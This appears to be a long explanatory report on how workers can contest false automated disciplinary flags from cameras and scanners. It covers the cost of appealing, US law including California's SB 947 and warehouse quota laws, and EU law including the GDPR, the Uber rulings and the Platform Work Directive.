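Suppose a false flag costs a delivery driver a $100 bonus. An appeal has a 25% chance of success and takes three hours, which the driver could spend earning $20 an hour. The expected gain is $25 and the cost is $60, so the driver would lose $35 on average by appealing, even though they did nothing wrong. Appealing would pay if the chance of success were above 60%, or if the appeal took less than 75 minutes.

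A fee makes this worse. At the same 25% chance of success, a driver who pays $200 for arbitration and can't get the fee back needs more than $800 at stake for the expected gain to exceed the fee.

Appealing can become worthwhile if the flag also counts towards dismissal. Suppose that letting it stand raises the driver's chance of dismissal by five percentage points, and that losing the job would cost $5,000 in missed pay. The flag then adds $250 in expected losses, so a 25% chance of removing it is worth $62.50. With the $25 expected from the bonus, the appeal is worth $87.50, more than the $60 it costs.

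But many workers don't expect to stay long. If the driver has a 50% chance of leaving before the flag could contribute to a dismissal, the appeal is worth only about $56, and it no longer pays. A workplace with high turnover may therefore have few appeals even if its write-ups are often wrong.

Fear of retaliation can also stop a worker from appealing, whether or not the company would retaliate. If this driver plans to stay but sees a 1% chance of losing the job for complaining, that adds $50 to the cost of the appeal, so it again isn't worth making. Tia Koonse of UCLA's Labor Center told the reporter of the POWER Orlando article that punishing one driver could be enough to stop others from organising. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues found that drivers hesitated to connect their accounts to outside software because they feared retaliation. Uber's automatic security system then warned some of them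 that they had signed in from the wrong city, which frightened them further. None of this shows how often companies actually retaliate.

AI has made it quicker to file a claim. The Fair Work Commission's president, Justice Hatcher, found that ChatGPT could prepare an unfair dismissal application and witness statement in under ten minutes, although it invented parts of the story, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. If a tool like this cut the driver's three hours to 30 minutes without reducing the chance of success, even an appeal over the bonus alone would be worthwhile, because it would cost $10 and have an expected return of $25.

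But easy filing can slow the process for everyone. The Fair Work Commission (2026) reported that it processed 57% of filings within three working days, against a target of 90%. Good drafting also can't make up for a weak case. In November 2026, Australia's Federal Court dismissed a deactivated Uber driver's AI-assisted challenge because it identified no error that the court could correct, as Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026) reports.

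### When unappealed flags add up

A worker may not know that a flag will matter later. Sandra C., who delivered groceries for Shipt in Texas, told Human Rights Watch that the company accused her of making more than 10% of her deliveries late and told her to take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery in over 60. She thought the course would be easier than an appeal, so she took it. Shipt then deactivated her, claiming that she hadn't completed the course. She had to retake it twice before Shipt reinstated her, and she estimates that she lost hundreds of dollars.

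The problem is worse when an employer dismisses workers who accumulate write-ups. Suppose the limit is three in a year, and a worker gets three false ones, each with a 25% chance of being reversed on appeal. A worker who appeals only the third has a 75% chance of dismissal. Appealing all three would reduce this to about 42%, if the results are independent, but would take nine hours. By the time the third write-up arrives, the deadline for appealing the first two has probably passed.

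If a worker doesn't appeal two minor write-ups, the employer may assume the worker accepted them. A deadline for appeals is reasonable because witnesses forget and companies delete footage. But if a third write-up could lead to dismissal, an employer that has kept the evidence could let the worker dispute all three first. Most workers would then never need to appeal a minor flag, and the rest would appeal when enough was at stake to justify the time.

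## What do United States laws let an employee do about an automated write-up?

In most of the United States, an employer can lawfully discipline or dismiss someone because of a false flag. The employee can challenge the decision only if a contract or a specific law covers it. California has passed a law that requires a person to check automated discipline, but it doesn't take effect until July 2027 and gives employees no right to appeal.

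### Why a false write-up is usually legal

Most American employees work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The law generally allows dismissals based on a mistake, so it generally allows mistaken write-ups too. If a camera misreads a yield sign and the employer fires the driver without watching the clip, the driver usually can't sue over the mistake alone. In Montana, however, employers need good cause to dismiss anyone who has completed probation.

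Under the at-will rule, employers don't have to defend every judgement about their staff in court, which may make them more willing to hire. Employees can also quit at any time, though losing a job usually hurts a driver more than a resignation hurts the company.

Some reasons for discipline are illegal. Gerald Bryson, the Amazon worker with the write-ups for counting errors, won before an administrative judge because Amazon had fired him for protesting about safety. His claim depended on why Amazon fired him, not on whether it had counted his errors correctly.

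Discrimination law can help when a system makes more mistakes with one group than another. Suppose a camera often fails to see women's seatbelts, and a company with 50 female and 150 male drivers writes up 10 of the women and 6 of the men. If sex made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in 500. At a company with 10 women and 30 men, similar rates would lead to write-ups for about two women and one man, which would happen by chance about one time in seven. So even if the camera was biased, drivers at small delivery companies would struggle to prove discrimination from their own employer's records.

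A write-up may also be too minor to sue over. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that an employee who claims discrimination over a transfer must show some harm to the terms or conditions of the job. A lost bonus would probably count as harm, but a warning with no consequences might not.

Contracts are the other main protection, and union contracts often require just cause for discipline. Illinois, Massachusetts and Michigan are among the states that let employees add a written rebuttal to their personnel file, but the write-up stays in the file.

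### What California's new law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers public and private employers of any size, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers. The enacted text, available from GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets these rules for decisions to discipline or dismiss an employee:

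- Sole reliance: the employer may not rely only on an automated decision system.
- Primary reliance: an employer that relies mainly on a system's output must have a person corroborate the decision.
- Doubtful output: the employer may not use output that it can't corroborate, or that the reviewer concludes is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.
- Notice: an employer that relied mainly on a system must tell the employee so in writing when it announces the decision.
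- Data: if the employee asks, the employer must then provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the system used.
- Penalty: each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

The words "incomplete or misleading" could help drivers who receive flags that are accurate but unfair. For example, if another car cuts in front of a van, a flag that omits the other car gives a misleading picture of the van's driver. A reviewer who notices this has to discard the flag.

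The act doesn't define "disciplinary decision", so it may not cover a lost bonus, the most common penalty Amazon's delivery drivers describe. It doesn't define "primarily" either. An employer with three camera flags and one vague customer complaint could argue that it relied on both about equally, and so didn't have to corroborate the flags or notify the driver.

It is also uncertain how the act applies to warehouse scanners. It defines an automated decision system to include software that turns data into a score or classification, but excludes a database. A productivity ranking should therefore qualify. An employer might argue that a list of gaps between scans is only a database, even if a manager uses it to discipline people for idling.

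### Corroborating a flag with its own data

The reviewer may corroborate a decision with the same data that the system used. This is less circular for a camera than for a scanner, because a video contains much more than the label the software gave it. A manager who watches the clip may see that the supposed stop sign was a yield sign. If a conveyor jam caused a gap in a scanner log, the log will still show only the gap.

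The act lists evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews only as examples of what a reviewer may use. The law firm CDF Labor Law tells employers that the reviewer will need to look at them, which would be good practice but isn't required. The act also doesn't require the reviewer to speak to the employee, who may be the only person who knows about the jam.

Personnel files can even make a false write-up look more credible. If a camera misreads the same sign every day, the driver's file may already contain several write-ups for running it. A reviewer could think those support the latest flag, although they all come from the same mistake.

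The act also sets no standard for how careful the review must be. In the earlier stop-sign example, if every flag that survived review led to a write-up, about 31% of the write-ups would be wrong after careful review and 65% after hasty review. A court might decide that a quick glance doesn't amount to corroboration, but an employer could comply with the act and still issue many false write-ups.

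### Who has to prove what

In a case about review or corroboration, once someone shows that the employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. This helps employees, because the employer holds the logs, the footage and the reviewer's notes.

Someone first has to find out that the employer used a system. A driver with a camera in the van will probably guess, but an office worker whose manager acted on a hidden productivity score may not. An employer that thinks it relied only partly on the score won't send a notice. Even when the burden of proof shifts to the employer, it has to prove that it followed the process, not that the flag was right.

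Employees can't sue for damages under the act because it creates no private right of action, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the bill's author. The state's Labor Commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce it. They can seek court orders, punitive damages and legal fees, and CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the remedies. The act forbids retaliation against employees who complain to the commissioner, but she doesn't have to take up every complaint.

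Another California law, the Private Attorneys General Act, may offer a way around this. It lets employees sue on the state's behalf to collect civil penalties for violations of the Labor Code, which SB 947 amends. SB 947 doesn't expressly rule out such lawsuits, but courts haven't yet decided whether employees can use them to enforce it. Most of the money would go to the state.

The $500 penalty will deter an employer only if violations are likely enough to be discovered. Suppose a proper review takes a manager 20 minutes and costs $15. An employer that cared only about the penalty would then save money by skipping reviews unless it expected to be penalized for at least 3% of the reviews it skipped. Legal fees and punitive damages make skipping riskier, as would counting a missing review and a missing notice as two violations.

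California's privacy rules might give some employees an appeal. The law firm Wilson Turner Kosmo's *June 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) notes that the rules separately regulate automated decisions by the companies they cover, and SB 947 leaves them in force. From January 2027, the rules generally require these companies to let people opt out of significant decisions that software makes without human involvement, such as suspensions and dismissals. A company doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. But if a manager has properly reviewed a decision, as SB 947 intends, it may no longer count as automated under the privacy rules, and the employee may have no right to an appeal.

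### How the bill became narrower

Senator McNerney first tried to regulate automated discipline in 2025, with a bill called SB 7. The table compares two versions of that bill with two versions of SB 947.

| | SB 7, July 2025 draft | SB 7, as vetoed | SB 947, 4 June 2026 draft | SB 947, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human check | Reviewer's own investigation | Review of output and any other relevant information | Independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly from the same data |
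| Worker's data | Access and correction | Copy of 12 months' data | Copy of 12 months' data | Description |
| Covers contractors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Right to appeal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Worker can sue | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The July 2025 draft came closest to making automated write-ups contestable. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7* (2025), a worker would have had 30 days to appeal, or 45 after asking for information about the decision, and could have submitted evidence. The employer would have had 14 business days to answer, through a reviewer who could overturn the decision and had played no part in it. A worker who won would have got the job back or had the discipline erased from the file within another 21 business days. The process would have taken at most about thirteen weeks.

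Legislators removed the appeal before passing SB 7. The version they passed still required employers to tell workers about automated systems at least 30 days before introducing them (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). In his October 2025 veto message, Governor Newsom agreed that unregulated use of these systems could harm workers. But he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even the most innocuous tools, and to a ban on using customer ratings as the main input for decisions about workers. He thought legislation should address specific misuses instead.

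These were fair objections to parts of the bill. A notice that a company uses scheduling software does little for someone who gets a false write-up months later. But the objections didn't apply to an appeal or a copy of the worker's data, either of which could help correct a mistake in a specific case.

SB 947, which followed in 2026, did not require advance notice. According to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), the 4 June draft let workers sue and gave them much more information on request. The employer would have had to identify the decision, the data, the system's output, any corroborating evidence and the name of the product. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators had removed the right to sue and the restriction on customer ratings by 16 June. Summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026)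 record further cuts over the summer. Workers would receive a description of the data instead of a copy, "employee" replaced "worker", and the Labor Commissioner was authorised, but no longer required, to enforce the law.

SB 947 is stronger than the vetoed bill, SB 7, in one respect. It expressly stops an employer from using output that a reviewer found to be wrong. SB 7 would have made a reviewer look at the output and any other relevant information, but it didn't expressly forbid the employer from using output found to be wrong.

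The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, argued that employers increasingly let software make pay decisions without oversight. It cited a ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20% of those managers, or 12% of all surveyed, let it decide without any human input. If the survey is roughly right, most managers already take part in these decisions, so how carefully they review them matters more than whether they are involved.

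The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that the bill would raise costs, would expose even the smallest employers to expensive lawsuits over any misstep, and could discourage the development of tools that reduce bias. They shared the concern about people losing their jobs solely because of software, but thought the bill went far beyond such cases. Their argument about lawsuits is weaker against the final act than it was against the 4 June draft, because employees can't directly enforce the final act in court.

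Several of the mistakes that the two committees cited might fall outside the enacted law:

- Delivery-van cameras penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. The drivers lost bonuses, which may not count as discipline.
- Uber Eats suspended a courier after a facial recognition check. Couriers who work as independent contractors aren't covered.
- A system locked a Californian software developer out of his workplace because of a data error, and he lost three weeks' pay. The act excludes "identity and access management tools", so his employer could have argued that the system was exempt.

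Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who calls the law and others signed with it a breakthrough. She says that until now there have been "literally no rules of the road" for employers' use of electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. This is a little overstated, since California already had its quota law and, from October 2025, rules against discrimination by automated systems. She also says that much more remains to be done, and a comparison of the drafts supports this view.

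### A false stop-sign flag under SB 947

Suppose in August 2027 a camera flags a delivery driver in Fresno three times in a week for running the same stop sign. The sign faces a side road, so the driver didn't have to stop. The company's policy is to issue a written warning after three flags.

The warning is discipline and the driver is an employee, so the act applies. The company has no evidence except the flags, so it must have someone corroborate them. A manager opens one of the clips and sees a van driving past a stop sign at 25 mph. The clip doesn't clearly show which road the sign faces, but the manager confirms the flags.

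The company then gives the driver the warning and a separate notice. The notice must state that the company relied mainly on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. It must also name someone to contact, explain the right to a description of the data, and mention the ban on retaliation. It doesn't have to identify the sign or include the clip.

The driver asks for the description, but the act sets no deadline for providing it. If the company replies that the system used "video and speed data", the driver learns almost nothing and could argue that the description isn't meaningful. A reply that gives the times, speeds and junction would be far more useful, because the driver could go to the junction and photograph the sign.

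The act doesn't require the manager to look at the photograph. If the manager does look and accepts that the camera was wrong, the company may no longer use those flags in a later decision, such as a dismissal for repeated warnings. The act doesn't expressly require the company to withdraw the warning it already issued, though most managers who admitted the mistake presumably would.

If the manager refuses to reconsider, the driver can complain to the Labor Commissioner. The company would show that a person had watched a clip and confirmed the flags before it issued the warning. That might well be enough to comply with the law, and the false warning would stay on the driver's record. The driver would have a much better case if the manager had never opened the clips, because the company couldn't show that anyone had corroborated the flags.

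### Warehouse quota laws

California has had a narrower law for large warehouses since 2022. It covers employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, and requires them to give each worker a written description of every quota the worker has to meet, including the consequences of missing it.

Workers who believe a quota made them miss breaks or violate safety rules can demand this description again, along with a copy of their own work-speed data for the last 90 days, whereas SB 947 provides only a description. The employer has 21 days to respond to the request, and workers can ask a court to order the employer to comply. If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of such a request or a complaint, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

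The law also limits quotas. According to *SB 947*, from the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, an employer may not punish a worker for missing a quota that doesn't leave enough time to use the toilet, including reasonable time to walk there. In the earlier example of five gaps in a picker's shift, one gap was a nine-minute trip to a distant toilet. At five items a minute, the picker would have picked 45 items in that time. If the picker missed the target by 30 items, the trip accounts for the whole shortfall, and the picker could argue that the write-up is illegal. This protection is unusual because it covers the reason for a gap. It wouldn't help with the gaps caused by the jammed conveyor, the manager's safety talk or the faulty scanner.

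New York passed a similar law in 2022. It also lets workers request six months of aggregated speed data for similar employees at the same site. A worker accused of being unusually slow compared with coworkers can use this data to check whether that is true. The data is less useful for disputing a single bad shift, since a 14-minute stoppage barely changes a six-month average.

Minnesota, Oregon and Washington have quota laws too. Washington's definition of a quota explicitly includes standards that separate time spent on tasks from time spent not doing them, so a worker there can more easily argue that a limit on time off task is a quota.

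Quota laws apply whether or not an employer uses AI, so a worker doesn't have to show how the software works. But they cover only warehouses, and they don't require anyone to check whether a write-up is correct. SB 947 specifically preserves quota rights, so from July 2027 a California warehouse worker may be able to use both laws.

### California's case against Amazon

In May 2024, California's Labor Commissioner cited Amazon for failing to give workers written quotas at two warehouses east of Los Angeles. 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations* reports that the penalty was $100 per violation, or $5,901,700 in total. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that the violations affected nearly 3,000 workers. That averages about 20 violations and $2,000 in penalties per worker.

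Amazon denied having fixed quotas and argued that it didn't need a quota system because it evaluated workers against their peers. The commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, replied that this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. A worker can't easily plan for a target that depends on how fast everyone else works. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Fined Nearly $6M over Warehouse Quotas in California* reports that one worker said Amazon had written her up for missing her target by one point, although she didn't know what the target was.

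Her count may have been accurate, so the write-up wasn't necessarily a false positive. But she couldn't check without knowing the target.

Amazon appealed and was waiting for a hearing in June 2024. It is unclear how the appeal ended or whether Amazon paid. The citations show how the commissioner interprets the law, but they don't settle whether ranking workers against each other creates a quota.

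Enforcement against employers other than Amazon has been modest. Jefferson Public Radio's *California hits Amazon with fines under warehouse worker law* (2024) reports 168 complaints in 2022, nearly 100 site visits, and citations against four other employers. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon fined nearly $6 million for violations at Inland Empire warehouses* (2024) reports that quota penalties had totalled $7.8 million since September 2023, about three quarters of it from Amazon's fines. These figures probably understate the law's effect. García-Brower said her office had contacted more than 1,000 employers and given those breaking the law a chance to fix the problem, but that Amazon "declined to engage".

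Workers in California don't need a lawyer to report an unlawful quota. According to the *AB 701 Legislative Report* from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, employees can report one to the office's field enforcement bureau, and members of the public can report violations too. Reporting a violation may improve practices across the whole warehouse, but the employee who reports it may still have an old write-up on file.

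### Other states and the federal government

New Jersey's bill, S4075, is pending, so it gives workers no rights yet. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when AI is used in decisions about discipline or dismissal. This notice helps an employee ask the right questions, but it doesn't require the employer to check the AI's flag.

Unions hope that other states will follow California. In a statement from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), the president of the Massachusetts Labor Federation called on her state to act. Liz Shuler, who leads the national AFL-CIO, contrasted SB 947 with the "self-regulation" by technology companies that she said President Trump had touted the day before Newsom signed the bill.

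The federal government could still prevent states from enforcing laws like these. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state rules on AI and automated decision systems, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel SB 947 by itself, because overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Quota laws would probably be harder to challenge as AI laws, because they regulate how fast people have to work, whether a computer or a supervisor times them.

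## What do European laws let a worker do about an automated decision?

Workers in Europe can ask a company for the data behind an automated decision and have the company correct mistakes in it. They have further rights if software alone made a decision with serious consequences. A newer EU law entitles people who work through platforms to written reasons and a review within two weeks, but most EU countries missed the December 2026 deadline for putting it into national law.

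### Getting the data and correcting it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers both employees and self-employed workers. Article 15 lets them request a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, normally for free. The company has one month to answer, or three if the request is complicated. Personal data includes footage of a driver, as well as scanner logs and scores linked to a particular worker. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data, whereas California's new law offers only a description.

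But the footage may no longer exist, partly because the GDPR generally requires companies to delete data they don't need. A worker who learns of a flag before the data is deleted can use Article 18 to make the company keep what the worker needs for a legal claim.

Article 16 lets workers have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. In a 2017 case about exam scripts, the Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. This favours a driver who stopped at a stop sign but whose record shows that the van ran it. The employer could argue that the record accurately logs what the camera reported, but an employer that keeps flags to judge how people drive needs to know whether they really stopped. A driver who braked because another car cut in could ask the company to add this to the record.

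While a company checks disputed data, Article 18 generally lets it store the data but not use it. So a driver who promptly disputes a flag can argue that the company must leave it out of the weekly score until someone has checked it. The article has exceptions, including one for protecting other people's rights, which an employer might invoke if it thought the driver was dangerous.

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

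Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

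Dismissal and deactivation are clearly significant. A single flag probably isn't, and a written warning or a lost bonus may or may not be. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a broad view of significance in its April 2023 ruling on Uber's pricing system. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, the court reasoned that the system sets the price of every trip, so its successive decisions together determine a driver's income. A driver who keeps losing bonuses over camera flags could make a similar argument.

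On the same day, the court ruled on the word "solely" in a case brought by four drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber's software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two employees then made the final decision. Under Uber's protocols, the employees had to consider facts besides the software's output.

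A lower court had accepted in 2021 that the involvement of two employees was meaningful human intervention. The Dutch law firm De Clercq reports that both had to agree before Uber could deactivate anyone. In principle, requiring two people to agree is a stronger safeguard than having one manager glance at a clip.

The appeal court wanted evidence that the employees' review made a difference. It ruled against Uber over three of the four drivers, partly because Uber hadn't shown how the reviewers influenced the decisions or what qualifications they had. The reviewers worked in Kraków and had not spoken to these three drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also noted a lack of examples or figures for cases where reviewers contacted a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The court concluded that the review was little more than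 symbolic.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating him, which made real human involvement plausible. The court didn't need to decide whether the interviewer had judged his case correctly, and it didn't decide whether the other three had committed fraud. Article 22 is about how a company makes a decision, so whether a driver wins under it doesn't depend on whether the flag was correct.

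The careful and hasty reviewers in the earlier example might both count as human involvement under Article 22 if they watched the clips and could overrule the camera. The difference between them would matter only if the hasty review was so superficial that it was merely symbolic.

A second ruling makes it harder for companies to rely on a nominal reviewer. In a December 2023 case about Schufa, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, if a vendor calculates a driver's safety score and the employer nearly always follows it, the score could count as the decision. Courts would still have to apply this reasoning to discipline at work.

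### Did Uber and Ola comply?

The appeal court ordered Uber to give the three drivers the data behind its decisions so they could check its accuracy. In two related cases, the court largely granted other drivers' requests for information about how Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, used their data. Ola had to explain its earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores".

Uber disagreed with the ruling and maintained that its decisions were based on human review. In October 2023, a court found that it had failed to comply with the order. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court ordered Uber to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. It is unclear whether Ola complied fully.

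Regulators can also act, though slowly. In 2020, the French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to France's data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The case moved to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022 and for not telling drivers enough about them. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently blocked those with low ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in the decisions, so the case didn't test how much human review is enough.

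Uber is appealing the fine. It told the Associated Press that the regulator had examined policies Uber dropped years ago, and that the company now has human reviews and lets drivers appeal, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). Even if the fine stands, the money goes to the state, so drivers who want compensation need to bring their own claims.

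The foundation Stichting WIE International is trying to bring such a claim for drivers in seven countries. The summary of its case, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, argues that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation breach Article 22. The case doesn't focus on discipline, and no court has ruled on it yet. If it succeeds, other workers would have a better idea of how much they could get in damages for an unlawful automated decision.

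Article 22 may change. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal from November 2025 that would turn it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that a company may let software decide even if a human could have made the decision. This would reduce uncertainty for companies but weaken the argument that Uber should have had someone review each case first.

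### What an explanation must contain

When a company makes a decision covered by Article 22, the worker can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Amsterdam court required the companies to disclose the factors they had considered and how much weight each carried, at an aggregate level. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings, adds that the information has to be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons for the decision. The companies said disclosure would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. The court allowed them to withhold some details, but not everything.

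In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to know which personal data the check had used and how, in a form that an ordinary person could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

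For a driver who received an automatic suspension, a useful explanation might be that the score was 58, the minimum was 60, and three stop-sign flags at one junction had lowered the score by 12 points. The driver would then know that removing those flags would have prevented the suspension, but would still need the footage to check whether they were correct.

The Amsterdam court limited the right to an explanation to decisions made solely by software. Metikoš thinks this reading is too narrow, because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person makes. He points out that Austria's data protection authority had ordered an explanation in 2020 for a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam approach, a company that adds a real human review may no longer have to explain its software. The driver whom Uber had interviewed didn't get the information that the other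 three did.

### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive avoids much of this problem because its main safeguards cover decisions that software supports as well as those it makes. The EU's member states adopted it in October 2024, with no government voting against it and only Germany abstaining, according to the blog post *Zero for 27* (Thoughts of European, 2026). The table lists the directive's main duties for platforms.

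| What the platform must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell workers in writing which automated systems it uses and what they take into account | First working day |
| Give written reasons for restricting, suspending or closing an account, or for refusing payment | The day the decision takes effect |
| Answer a worker's request for a review in writing | Two weeks after the request |
| Correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights | Two weeks after the decision |
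| Evaluate how its automated systems affect workers | At least every two years |

A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must also have enough staff to oversee its automated systems, with the training and authority to overrule them. It must not punish staff for overruling a system, which should remove one reason to confirm doubtful flags. A platform could still discourage reversals informally, for instance by giving reviewers too many cases.

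The limits on monitoring are stricter than the GDPR's. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data while people aren't working or offering to work, or identify someone by searching a database of faces. Platforms can still compare a courier's selfie with that courier's stored photo, so the kind of check that Pa Edrissa Manjang disputed with Uber Eats could continue.

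Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March because its software flags one of her deliveries as possibly faked. The platform must give her written reasons that day. If she asks for a review on 3 March, the platform has until 17 March to answer. If she normally earns €90 a day, she could lose about €1,440 in the 16 days from her suspension to that deadline. Under the GDPR alone, the platform could take until 3 April to send her data, or 3 June if the request was complicated.

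The two-week limits are slightly inconsistent. The platform has to correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of making it, which in this case would be 15 March, two days before its answer is due. National laws may resolve this.

It is also unclear how far the directive covers lost earnings. If the platform can't correct the decision, it must offer adequate compensation. A platform might restore the courier's account on 17 March and claim that this fully corrects the decision. She could reply that it doesn't replace her lost earnings from the previous 16 days. Uber made an argument similar to the platform's against Mohammad Shareef Hotak in Australia and lost. The directive's general right to redress, which includes compensation, supports the courier's position.

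### Who is covered?

The directive's rules on automated decisions cover people who work through digital labour platforms, including many who are really self-employed. But the right to a review excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation, which has its own rules on suspensions. Under a separate part of the directive, a worker is legally presumed to be an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

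The EU's Platform Work Directive doesn't cover a picker in an ordinary warehouse, even if software sets every task and measures every gap between scans. The directive defines a platform as a service that organises individuals' work at a customer's request, and an employer that assigns tasks to its own staff normally doesn't fit this definition. It is less clear whether the directive covers delivery drivers who work for a contractor. It protects people who work for a platform through an intermediary, but a retailer's parcel network may not be a platform.

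### Where does the directive apply?

The member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 did so, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). The four appear to be Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed all of them except Lithuania on 1 December. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian news report published three days later, includes Lithuania.

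Some countries could take much longer. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, about half of the countries without a law were debating one, while eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. France's labour minister had said the country would be late. The Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late with a whistleblower protection law. But these cases take years, and the money doesn't go to the workers.

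A courier in Germany or France can't simply sue a private platform for breaching the directive, because directives bind governments. The courier can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible. In some circumstances, people who lose money because a government failed to adopt a directive can also claim damages from that government, though this would be a slow way to recover a few weeks' pay.

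The GDPR applies throughout the EU without needing a national law, so couriers can use Articles 15, 16 and 22 now. They can also use national employment and discrimination law. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that reduced riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. The system was unlawful because it ignored why riders were absent, though it may have recorded every absence correctly.

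### Rules for ordinary employees

National employment law is often more useful to employees than EU law because it lets them contest whether they did what the employer accused them of. In France, an employee can ask a labour court to cancel an unjustified disciplinary measure, and any remaining doubt counts in the employee's favour. A French employer should therefore lose if its only evidence is a flag from the camera in the earlier example, whose flags are right 32% of the time. German employees can sue to have an unjustified written warning removed from their personnel file.

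Workers' representatives may be able to prevent some false positives. German works councils, which employees elect, have a say in whether and how an employer uses technology to monitor staff. A council could agree to cameras in vehicles on the condition that no driver receives a warning before seeing the clip. In Spain, companies have to tell works councils how an algorithm operates if it affects working conditions.

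In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for all workers, not only platform workers. The Commission has also been preparing a broader law on job quality that could cover the subject. The Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* lists transparency and human oversight among the principles for algorithmic management. No such law is in force, and Parliament and the member states would have to approve any proposal.

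### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employees too. It classifies AI as high-risk if employers use it to decide on promotions or dismissals, to assign tasks based on people's behaviour, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. A camera that scores drivers would probably qualify as high-risk, but a scanner that counts minutes without a scan might not be AI under the act if it only applies a fixed rule that a person wrote.

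Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system. They must also assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The logs could help a worker who finds out late that the system flagged them, though they may not include video. The companies that make these systems must, among other duties, design them so that overseers are aware of automation bias.

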